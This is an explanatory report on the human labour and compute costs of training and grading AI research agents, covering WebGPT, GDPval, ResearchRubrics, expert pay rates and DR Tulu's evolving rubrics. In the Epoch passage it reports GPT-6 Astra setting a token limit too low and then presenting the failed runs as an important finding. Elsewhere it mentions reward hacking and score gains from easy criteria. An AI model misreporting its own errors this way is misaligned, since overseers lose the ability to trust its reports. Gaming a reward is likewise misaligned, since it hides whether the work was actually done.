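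WebGPT's claim-by-claim marking should have made labellers less likely to reward irrelevant citations. For most of the project, however, the full procedure was required in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, labellers could skip everything except the final verdict. Newer models' claims still need to be checked against their sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 of these models as research agents and reported that their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Accuracy also fell as the agents searched more.

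### The labour behind the data

The demonstrations took about 1,550 hours at 15 minutes each, and the comparisons took about 3,590 hours at ten minutes each. The total of 5,140 hours is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person, not counting recruitment, trial periods and the researchers' own checks. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for an expert, a demonstration would cost $15, compared with at most $7.41 for a SWE-smith trajectory.

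Model-written trajectories have since largely replaced human demonstrations, mainly because human ones are expensive to collect and hard to scale, as the survey *Deep Research* (2025) notes. *AgentSynth* (2025) puts the average cost of its model-written computer-use trajectories at $0.60, which would pay for 36 seconds of a person's work at $60 an hour. But a model that imitates another model tends to fall short of its teacher. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used a model to write web tasks, demonstrate them and check the results. The agent they trained completed 41.5% of the tasks on WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, while its teacher completed 51.2%.

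People still record demonstrations of ordinary computer use, and *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes a team of about 70 for this work. For *OpenCUA* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 recordings of people using desktop software, averaging 18.6 steps each. The recordings show what people did but not why, and a model trained directly on the actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning behind each step and flag mistaken steps, and they excluded the flagged steps from training. SERA's results also fell sharply without the teacher's reasoning, so human demonstrations may need a model to add the reasoning.

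A person could answer one of WebGPT's questions in 15 minutes. Professional work takes much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of seven hours per task and over an hour per graded comparison. The table applies those times to a data set of WebGPT's size.

| | Number | Hours for WebGPT | Hours at GDPval's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,209 | 1,550 | 43,500 |
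| Comparisons | 21,548 | 3,590 | At least 21,500 |
| Total | | 5,140 | At least 65,000 |

The total rises almost thirteenfold, to more than 32 years of full-time work. Model-written trajectories could replace the demonstrations and save 43,500 hours, but experts would still need at least 21,500 hours to compare the results.

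## GDPval and ResearchRubrics: what expert tasks and grading cost

GDPval, the source of the times in that table, is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) mentions three of the tasks: filing a fictional person's tax return, making slides for a resort, and cutting a commercial from stock footage. Unlike the figures in a tax return, the quality of a slide deck can't be checked against an answer key.

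The task writers had worked in their occupation for 14 years on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. For each task, they supplied a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work that answers it. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and a few take weeks. Other experts then reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, with revisions in between.

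The finished work therefore represents about 9,240 hours, or more than four and a half years of full-time work for one person. Experts based the tasks on their actual work, so OpenAI may not have paid for all of those hours. The roughly 6,600 reviews would add another 3,300 hours if each took half an hour.

### Grading one model

The published results cover 220 of the tasks, which OpenAI also released. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and unlabelled work by a person and a model, ranked the results and explained their ranking. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each result:

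220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons

A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading a single model took at least 1,980 hours, about a year of full-time work. For the seven models in the paper, the total would be nearly 14,000 hours. The real figure may be lower, because experts could rank more than two results at once, reading the request only once.

Removing the labels did not fully hide the source of the work. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, Claude often wrote in the first person, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. An expert who favoured one model could have recognized its work.

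### What 71% agreement means

Two experts agreed 71% of the time. WebGPT's labellers, who spent about ten minutes on each comparison, agreed 73% of the time. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the experts' verdicts were no more uniform even though they spent an hour on each one. Graders of professional work often consider style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and they have more files to read.

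The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how accurate each verdict is. Suppose that one result in each pair really is better, that nobody declares a tie, and that every expert picks the better one with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q = 0.82, so an expert would be wrong in 18% of comparisons. OpenAI also trained a model to grade in place of the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. If g is the model's accuracy, then qg + (1 − q)(1 − g) = 0.66, which gives g = 0.75. The automatic grader is therefore wrong in 25% of comparisons, compared with 18% for an expert, although the two agreement rates are only five points apart.

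Suppose a developer trains on these verdicts, giving an attempt a reward of 1 when the grader prefers it and 0 otherwise. With a perfect grader, the better attempt would always score one point more than the worse one. The average difference shrinks to about two-thirds of a point with an expert and about half a point with the automatic grader. RL would still push the model in the right direction on average, but more weakly, so it would need more attempts.

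Extra verdicts help if the mistakes are random. Taking the majority of three experts raises accuracy from 82% to 92%, at three times the cost. Running the automatic grader three times would help much less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it overrates long documents, the extra verdicts will also favour length. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the automatic grader a full substitute for experts, and they do not provide its grades for every task.

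All of this assumes that there is a better result. Two marketing managers can disagree about a campaign without either being wrong, and averaging their verdicts then gives a compromise between their tastes. The 71% figure doesn't separate such disagreements from mistakes. A model trained on the average may learn to produce work that few graders dislike, which may not be what a particular client wants.

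### How well current models do

In 2025, the best model on GDPval was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Many of GPT-5's losses were due to formatting, and prompting it to check its own files raised its win rate by five percentage points. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%.

Newer results against human experts are scarce. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites other tests of computer use and professional work. The 1,980 expert hours needed per model may be one reason. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* covers newer models, but it uses Elo ratings, which rank models against each other. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1890 points and GPT-5.5 had 1769. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude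 Opus 4.8 would win about two-thirds of their comparisons, but this doesn't show whether an employer would accept either model's work.

Other tests suggest that employers often would not accept an agent's work in place of a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an agent's work on a project is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, far below the 71% that its predecessor GPT-5.2 scored on GDPval by a similar standard. Much of the gap must come from the choice of tasks. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when some of it was removed.

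Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the context a new employee would get, and had one attempt without help. Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on what it expects of employees, so a task would be safe to hand over only if a model scored 100%.

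In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch did drop one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

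In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong's result and OpenAI's claim can both be true, since Epoch is one research institute with its own house style, and a chart it would send back might be accepted elsewhere.

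A score of 65% is of limited use to an employer but useful for training, because GRPO can learn from the differences between flawed attempts. The risk is that training raises the score by meeting the easy criteria, as in the medical example earlier. Hong and colleagues suspect that easier items already account for much of the 65%. For instance, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

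### ResearchRubrics: 28 hours per prompt

GDPval's experts have to read every new result. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rubrics written by people, which a model can apply as often as needed. This benchmark for deep research agents has 101 prompts, on subjects from historical analysis to consumer advice. Each prompt has its own rubric of 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593.

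Three people worked on each prompt. The first drafted the prompt and its rubric, and the second criticized the draft and sent it back until both were satisfied. The third, who had not been involved until then, reviewed the result and made final changes. No language model wrote any of the criteria, because Sharma and colleagues worried that people who only check a model's draft will anchor on it.

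The weights run from −5 to 5, and a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory. Some criteria cover things the user never asked for but a well-informed person would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. These criteria are hard to write, because the prompt gives no hint of them, and hard to meet. The best agents in the study, Google's and OpenAI's 2025 research tools, met less than 68% of all criteria on average, and one of the two main reasons was that they missed implicit context.

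Building ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion. An expert could do four average GDPval tasks in the time it took to specify what one good research report should contain. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong technical background who is good at designing and grading tasks. These experts weren't specialists in each subject, but they worked only in areas they knew.

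Sharma and colleagues report that grading by rubric agrees closely with expert judgement. They also found that rubric design affects how well model judges match people, and they compared yes-or-no verdicts with a three-level scale that allows partial credit. This kind of agreement measures something narrower than GDPval's 66% does. A person and a model judge may agree on every criterion for a heat-pump report, including whether it explains the effect of subsidies, even if no client would want the report. If the rubric's writers left out something important, the judge has no instruction to look for it.

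### From test sets to training tasks

OpenAI made GDPval and Scale AI made ResearchRubrics to evaluate models rather than train them. GDPval's experts submitted finished files without a record of how they had made them, so there are no trajectories to imitate. To use the tasks for SFT, a developer would still have to run a model on them and pay someone to pick the good attempts.

Having experts grade every attempt is impractical for RL. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per task. With one expert comparison per attempt, a single pass through GDPval's 220 public tasks would take at least 14,080 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. A developer who wants to use RL therefore has to pay people to write the grading standard and have a model apply it, as in ResearchRubrics. In the cost formula, this moves the human hours from V, which the developer pays for every attempt,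 to T, which the developer pays once per task.

T becomes a problem in training, which needs many more tasks. Kourabi and Patel note that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Writing that many research prompts at the pace of ResearchRubrics would take about 684,000 hours, or about 340 years of full-time work for one person. A large company could hire enough people, but it would have to pay and supervise them all.

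A grader's mistakes also do more harm in RL training, where they encourage reward hacking. In an evaluation, they usually change a model's score only slightly, and often affect all models alike. One person Barber and Denain interviewed said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Another said that meeting this requirement takes a great many rounds of checking.

Training tasks must also suit the model's current ability. Interviewees wanted a range of difficulty, including some tasks the model has not yet solved and others it solves 5% or 30% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. If no attempt has succeeded, the task may be impossible, so a second expert should try to solve it without seeing the answer. For a task like those in GDPval, this means another seven hours of work. Once developers have trained their model on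 a task, it is no longer a fair test of that model.

### What experts charge

The cost of these hours depends heavily on which company is hiring. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from the public job boards of companies that recruit people for this work. The table shows the highest and lowest median rates that companies advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026.

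| Field | Highest hourly median | Lowest hourly median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

These are advertised rates, and people may earn less. Some of the difference reflects the countries where each company hires, but it is still large among jobs open to US residents, where medians for law, medicine and finance together range from $24 to $300. The lab ordering the work pays more than the expert receives because the recruiting company takes a margin. The next table prices the hours at the $60 assumed earlier and at the $180 that the best-paying companies advertise for doctors and accountants.

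| Work | Hours | At $60 | At $180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing all 1,320 GDPval tasks once | 9,240 | $554,000 | $1.66 million |
| Grading one model on 220 of them | 1,980 | $119,000 | $356,000 |
| Writing one ResearchRubrics prompt and rubric | 27.7 | $1,660 | $4,990 |

At $60 an hour, a ResearchRubrics prompt would cost near the top of the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain's interviewees usually saw for a training task. At that rate, $200 buys a little over three hours of work, less than half the time it takes to do an average GDPval task once. A vendor selling professional tasks at $200 must be using lower-paid people, simpler tasks or substantial help from models.

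### What labs buy

A single task can cost $20,000, but interviewees called that rare and linked it to very complex software work. Environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents do their tasks, cost more. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. But one environment can support hundreds of tasks. If the cost is spread over 200 tasks, the website copy adds about $100 to the price of each task and the Slack copy adds about $1,500. A lab that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same material to competitors.

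Interviewees said the main difficulty is maintaining quality while making more tasks. One founder said the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, not recruiting them. A researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors aren't "just using LLMs". If they are, the lab pays expert rates for a rubric it could have generated itself, with whatever blind spots the model has. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some start-ups were trying to have models write them.

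Labs use most of these tasks for RL. But one founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean more towards SFT, because a large RL system is hard to build while trajectories are easy to add to an existing training mix. SFT also suits tasks on which attempts hardly differ in quality, and it needs less grading. In the earlier example, having an expert spend an hour grading each attempt adds about $240 to the cost of an SFT trajectory. At the same rate, grading a group of 64 attempts for RL would cost $3,840 each time the task came up. Labs also combine the two methods by saving successful RL attempts and reusing them as SFT examples.

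### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells tasks to labs, argued in August 2025 that labs were paying too little for each one. Their estimate starts from the length of an attempt. They reckoned that attempts at the hardest training tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens and would reach 500,000 within a year, because lengths had been growing fivefold annually. They valued the tokens at $15 per million, the price at which xAI sold the output of its Grok 4 model, since a lab could sell the same computing capacity to customers. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

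500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480

per task. If a lab uses each task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues then treat tasks and compute as complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without enough of the other. A $200 task and a $2,000 task differ in price by a factor of ten, but adding $2,400 of compute to each brings the totals to $2,600 and $4,400. The cheaper task is the better buy only if the model learns at least 59% as much from it. With shorter attempts and less compute, that threshold would be lower. This is why they expected task prices to rise along with compute, to a few thousand dollars within about a year. They also expected labs to move from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors to specialists who spend months on the work.

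The argument depends on whether the model learns more from a more expensive task. If $200 buys a sound task, spending $2,000 on it wastes $1,800, however much the compute costs. Developers can also find some bad tasks before spending much on them. Eight trial attempts at Mechanize's prices would cost $60 and would identify most tasks that the model always solves. They would not distinguish impossible tasks from those it solves only occasionally, and they wouldn't necessarily catch a grader that rewards the wrong thing, because such a task still produces a healthy mix of high and low scores. Paying for careful work makes most sense as protection against a faulty grader, which is more likely when the task is open-ended.

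The compute estimate is uncertain too. Attempts do not always get longer with each new model. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Turns can vary in length, so this is only indirect evidence about tokens. A lab with idle chips also gives up less than $15 per million tokens by using them for training.

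The one-year period of Erdil and colleagues' forecast ended in August 2026. Barber and Denain's interviews, which seem to date from around the start of 2026, put the usual price below "a few thousand dollars", though the top of the range was close to that. Much of this market is private, so outsiders can't tell whether typical prices have since passed $2,000. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic, a large buyer, deals with more than a dozen vendors because it wants environments to become a commodity and their prices to fall.

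Labs still generate coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel expected leading labs to mine old pull requests and insert artificial bugs, much as SWE-smith does for a few cents per task, and Alibaba's Qwen team built 800,000 tasks in 2026 with a pipeline of that kind. Existing tests make these tasks reasonably sound at almost no cost, so spending more would improve them little.

Professional work fits the forecast better. The research firm SemiAnalysis had 14 specialized data companies make only 206 tasks for its GDPx evaluation, in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The best model scored 12% when the test came out in early November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Mercor, one of the companies that recruit experts for labs, had bankers, consultants and lawyers write the tasks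 for *APEX-Agents* (2026). These are again evaluation sets, so they show that customers exist for small numbers of difficult expert tasks, but not that labs pay thousands of dollars per task to train on them.

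## DR Tulu: grading research reports against rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu, an open deep research agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, trained on about 9,000 research questions, and language models wrote all the rubrics. At the pace of ResearchRubrics, people would need about 250,000 hours to write rubrics for that many questions. DR Tulu's approach builds on July 2025 work by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, who used model-written rubrics to train models that answered in a single response, without searching. Those rubrics stayed the same throughout training.

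### Fixed rubrics for single answers

Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with reference answers, from existing data sets. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each medical question using its reference answer, and o3-mini did the same for the science questions. A typical rubric had seven or eight criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

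One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. The two essential criteria require the answer to apply the formula and recommend the lower dose. Five others cover points such as the reason for a partial correction and the correct use of the patient's data.

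The team tried two ways of turning such a rubric into a reward. Explicit aggregation is the weighted average described earlier, with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Suppose an answer calculates the 780 correctly but advises giving all of it at once. It could still meet the criteria for the formula (1.0), the patient's data (0.7) and an optional remark about the test results (0.3). It would then earn 2.0 of 5.3 possible points, a reward of 0.38, even though the dose is five times too high. A judge that gives one overall rating can mark the whole answer down for the dose. Implicit aggregation gave better results overall, but a single rating doesn't show a developer which criteria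 an answer failed.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, implicit aggregation produced a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and one of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because that test has an answer key.

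A further experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training on plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric raised the score to 31.7%, about the same as using a rubric drafted without a reference answer. A rubric drafted from a reference answer raised it further, to 35.9%. SFT on expert answers gave only 20.4%, so expert answers seem to have been more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy.

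Under explicit aggregation, a checkable task, such as a mathematics or coding problem, can also be treated as a rubric with one criterion. The single weight cancels out of the average, so the score is just the verdict, 1 or 0. The same training code can therefore handle both checkable and open-ended tasks, and a rubric can combine criteria that a program checks with others that need a judge.

The weaknesses of fixed rubrics matter more for research reports. A good reference answer may not exist, and a poor one leaves the model writing the rubric to make up the missing criteria. For one chemistry question, the reference answer was a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model produced seven criteria from it, including one that requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a non-existent word copied from the question.

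Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models also have trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score (37.2% either way). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely misses some possible standard of quality.

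### GPT-5 as the teacher

DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. When Shao and colleagues applied RL to it directly in early trials, it used its tools poorly and wrote weak reports. They therefore ran SFT before RL, using the 16,000 trajectories described earlier.

The long questions came mostly from real users of Search Arena and of OpenScholar, Ai2's system for questions about scientific literature. GPT-5 rated each question from 1 to 5 for how much searching and planning it needed. The instructions gave "hello" as an example of a 1 and "best running watch" as an example of a 3. Only about 20% of the OpenScholar questions and 10% of the Search Arena questions passed this filter.

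GPT-5 then answered the questions with the same kinds of search tools that DR Tulu would use. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-5's internal reasoning, so Shao and colleagues told the model to write out its thinking before each tool call and before the answer. DR Tulu thus learned from these written explanations, which may differ from how GPT-5 reached its decisions.

About 9,250 of the trajectories answer long user questions and 5,800 answer short ones. The other 1,000 came from an older Ai2 system that did all its searching before it started writing. GPT-4.1 turned that system's records into step-by-step trajectories by inventing a search query for each section of each report.

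The team checked the long reports only for format, but the results suggest that this loose filter did little harm. SFT raised DR Tulu's average on four research benchmarks from 31.9 to 53.9. The model did much worse on all the long-form benchmarks when the long trajectories were left out, but removing the short ones hardly changed those scores. Training on only 5% of the data, about 800 trajectories, brought substantial gains, and using more than half of the data added little on long reports.

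Shao and colleagues also had the trained agent write new trajectories, then applied a stricter check, training the agent only on those that scored above 0.6 for both rubric coverage and citation precision. The extra training helped slightly at first, but after RL the agent did worse than one that had skipped it, so they went back to the original version for the main run.

### How the rubric changes

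RL used only long questions, about 5,000 of them from Search Arena and OpenScholar and 4,000 from Gunjal and colleagues' data sets. Training on each question works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for the question on the web or in a collection of scientific papers. GPT-4.1-mini reads the top results and writes a starting rubric, which applies throughout training. The 4,000 questions from Gunjal and colleagues keep the rubrics they came with.
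2. The agent makes eight attempts at the question, each with its own searches.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all eight attempts, including the search results, and compares them. It then proposes up to five new criteria that the rubric does not yet cover. Positive criteria reward a strength or a useful finding, and negative ones penalize a fault.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges every attempt on every criterion, old and new, and GRPO updates the agent.
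5. A program removes any added criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the highest standard deviation, and they apply again the next time the question comes up.

The table shows how the last step might work for the heat-pump report, with four attempts instead of eight.

| Added criterion | Scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
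| Copies long passages from a source (negative) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Explains why shipments and installations differ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 |
| Mentions the shortage of installers | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Gives a sales total for the latest year | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

DR Tulu drops the criterion that checks for the sales total. Every attempt includes the total, so the criterion adds the same amount to every reward and the agent learns nothing from it. Keeping it would still require one verdict per attempt. As the agent improves, every attempt meets more of the criteria, and GPT-4.1 replaces those with harder ones.

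But a high standard deviation doesn't make a criterion important. If half of the reports contain a table, the criterion "contains a table" has a standard deviation of 0.50 and ranks above the one about shipments. If all eight reports make the same serious mistake, a criterion against that mistake has a standard deviation of zero and also drops out. The permanent starting rubric offers some protection, and GPT-4.1 can propose the lost criterion again once a report avoids the mistake.

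Faults are hard to foresee, so GPT-4.1 writes the negative criteria after seeing them. In a small test, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The starting rubric required only that the response mention the first paper on the subject. Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey, a known quirk of Qwen models. New criteria penalized irrelevant code, which became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric.

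### Why the rubric writer can know more than the agent

GPT-4.1 can judge what a good report should contain, even though it performs poorly as a research agent itself, because it has more information than the agent and because comparing reports is easier than writing one. An agent has only the pages it found in one attempt, while GPT-4.1 is given the results of eight attempts side by side. If only one attempt opened the page explaining that a trade association counts shipments, GPT-4.1 can turn that discovery into a criterion and apply it to the other seven reports. The agent is never shown the rubric, so it can meet the criterion in future only by finding and using the same kind of evidence.

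Access to search results makes the criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues distinguish a vague criterion like "discusses benchmarks" from one that names the benchmarks a report should mention. A report can meet the vague criterion with a superficial or invented remark. Of the criteria a model wrote from memory, 22% were specific, compared with 56% of those in the search-based starting rubrics and 52% of those added during training.

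Specific criteria can be wrong, however, and a wrong one trains the agent to repeat an error. A version of GPT-4o with web search gave the factual claims in the added criteria a perfect score for accuracy, compared with 0.94 for those in criteria written from memory. The perfect score may overstate their accuracy, because GPT-4o was instructed not to lower it for claims that it could neither confirm nor refute. If all eight attempts relied on the same mistaken web page, GPT-4.1 might have no evidence against it.

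### Rewards for format, searching and citations

Three smaller rewards supplement the rubric. The format reward gives 0.5 for marking the final answer correctly, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one search. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1.

The citation reward automates part of what WebGPT's labellers did when they marked how well each claim's sources supported it. A model splits the report into claims and gives each one two scores. The support score, s, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it. The relevance score, p, is 1 or 0. If a claim has no citation, p is 1, and s is 0 if the claim needed a source and 1 if it didn't. The claim's overall score is 2sp/(s + p), or 0 if both s and p are 0.

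| Claim in the heat-pump report | s | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sales figure that its source confirms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A subsidy figure that its source partly confirms | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A forecast without a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A well-known fact without a source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67. The citation reward is 0.6 times this average plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a text the agent retrieved. If all of them do, the report gets 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.8. It would receive the full 0.4 even if the retrieved texts had nothing to do with its claims.

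These checks need many calls to a model and slowed training considerably, so Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps, when it had stopped improving. In a comparison from step 650 to step 1,300, the agent trained without the reward scored 61.2 on average and the agent trained with it scored 60.6. Citations later got worse in the main run, a decline that the comparison was apparently too short to show, and the team switched the reward back on at step 3,350 for the rest of training.

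### Results and cost

| Benchmark | Judge | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench (health) | GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (scientific literature) | GPT-4.1-mini | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general) | Gemini 2.5 models | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Average, as published | | 31.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 |

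The four SFT scores average 54.5, so RL added about 11 points. The final average is close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's 2025 Deep Research system and 15.6 points above Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open agent in the comparison. Much of the lead over Tongyi comes from ScholarQA-CS2, which gives marks for citations that Tongyi's agent does not provide. On the other three benchmarks, the lead averages 6.8 points. OpenAI's system cost about $1.80 per question on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with $0.002 for DR Tulu.

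SFT took 136 GPU hours, and RL took about 27,000, or 70 days on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each of the 4,000 training steps used 32 questions with eight attempts each:

4,000 × 32 × 8 = 1,024,000 attempts

At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the RL run would cost $54,000, or about five cents per attempt, plus fees for searches and judging. Paying an expert $60 to spend an hour grading each attempt would have cost $61 million.

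Each verdict from a model judge is cheap, but training requires many of them. If ten criteria apply to each question, grading eight attempts at one question takes 80 verdicts, and the whole run takes over ten million. Writing new criteria adds little to the total. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a model to write increasingly demanding criteria, reports 32 judge calls per training step with fixed rubrics and 40 when a model also writes new criteria for each of the step's eight questions. Its own method needs about 80 calls per step.

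The search and model services limited how many requests Shao and colleagues could send, so more chips would not have shortened the 70 days. The team also ran out of search credits several times, and for a while every web search returned an error, but DR Tulu kept improving on most benchmarks. Even when a search engine works, its results change between searches, which adds some randomness to the rewards. When the team sent Google the same 100 queries twice within a short interval, on average only 7.7 of the top ten results were the same.

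### How much the changing criteria add

To test the added criteria, Shao and colleagues trained one agent with the full method and another with only the search-based starting rubrics. Over 2,500 steps, the first agent led by up to two points on average across three benchmarks, and the gap was still growing. Both agents did better than one trained with random rewards. Up to that point, then, most of the benefit of RL came from the fixed starting rubrics.

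A shorter test compared kinds of fixed rubric, starting from an early SFT version that averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the average was 54.8 with one generic rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory, and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Nearly all of the gains were on ScholarQA-CS2. Even with search-based rubrics, the other three scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. This may be because the team used only questions about scientific literature for this test.

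The advantage of changing criteria also depends on the model that writes them. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and changing rubrics on medical, writing and science tasks, with three training runs per method and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent judge. The rubric writer was the same size as the model in training. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2 with changing rubrics and 52.9 with fixed ones, and a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1 with either. Training the model to write better criteria as well as better answers raised the averages to 56.3 and 61.1. Unlike DR Tulu, these models had no search results to draw on, so a weak rubric writer had no extra information to make up for its lack of skill.

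New criteria may also have little effect if the scoring method stays the same. Suppose a report earns 18 of 20 points, and the rubric writer notices that it contains invented statistics. A new negative criterion with a weight of −1 lowers its reward only from 0.90 to 0.85. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a model revise the scoring rules as well as the criteria, for instance by adding a separate penalty for serious flaws. Every five training steps, the model can propose changes, and a program tests them on recent attempts before adopting any. On writing and role-play tasks, this approach beat both fixed rubrics and DR Tulu's method according to all three judges. Li and colleagues did not test it on research agents.

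### The human work that remains

DR Tulu's training used no human demonstrations of web research, human comparisons of its reports, or human-written rubrics. WebGPT's contractors spent about 5,140 hours on demonstrations and comparisons. In the cost formula, T falls to the price of a search and a few model calls, and V falls to the price of the judge's verdicts.

The questions still came from real users of Search Arena and OpenScholar, and filtering their questions is much easier than inventing realistic ones. A developer in a field without records of user questions would have to find another source. The 4,000 questions from Gunjal and colleagues also depend on reference answers written by experts or stronger models.

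DR Tulu also needed a stronger teacher, GPT-5, which had learned from a vast amount of human writing and feedback. RL without SFT greatly improved Qwen3-8B, but not as much as RL after SFT on 5% of the trajectories. The method therefore suits a developer who wants a small, cheap agent that approaches the quality of existing ones. A laboratory that already has the best model has no stronger teacher, although it could pay experts for a few hundred demonstrations.

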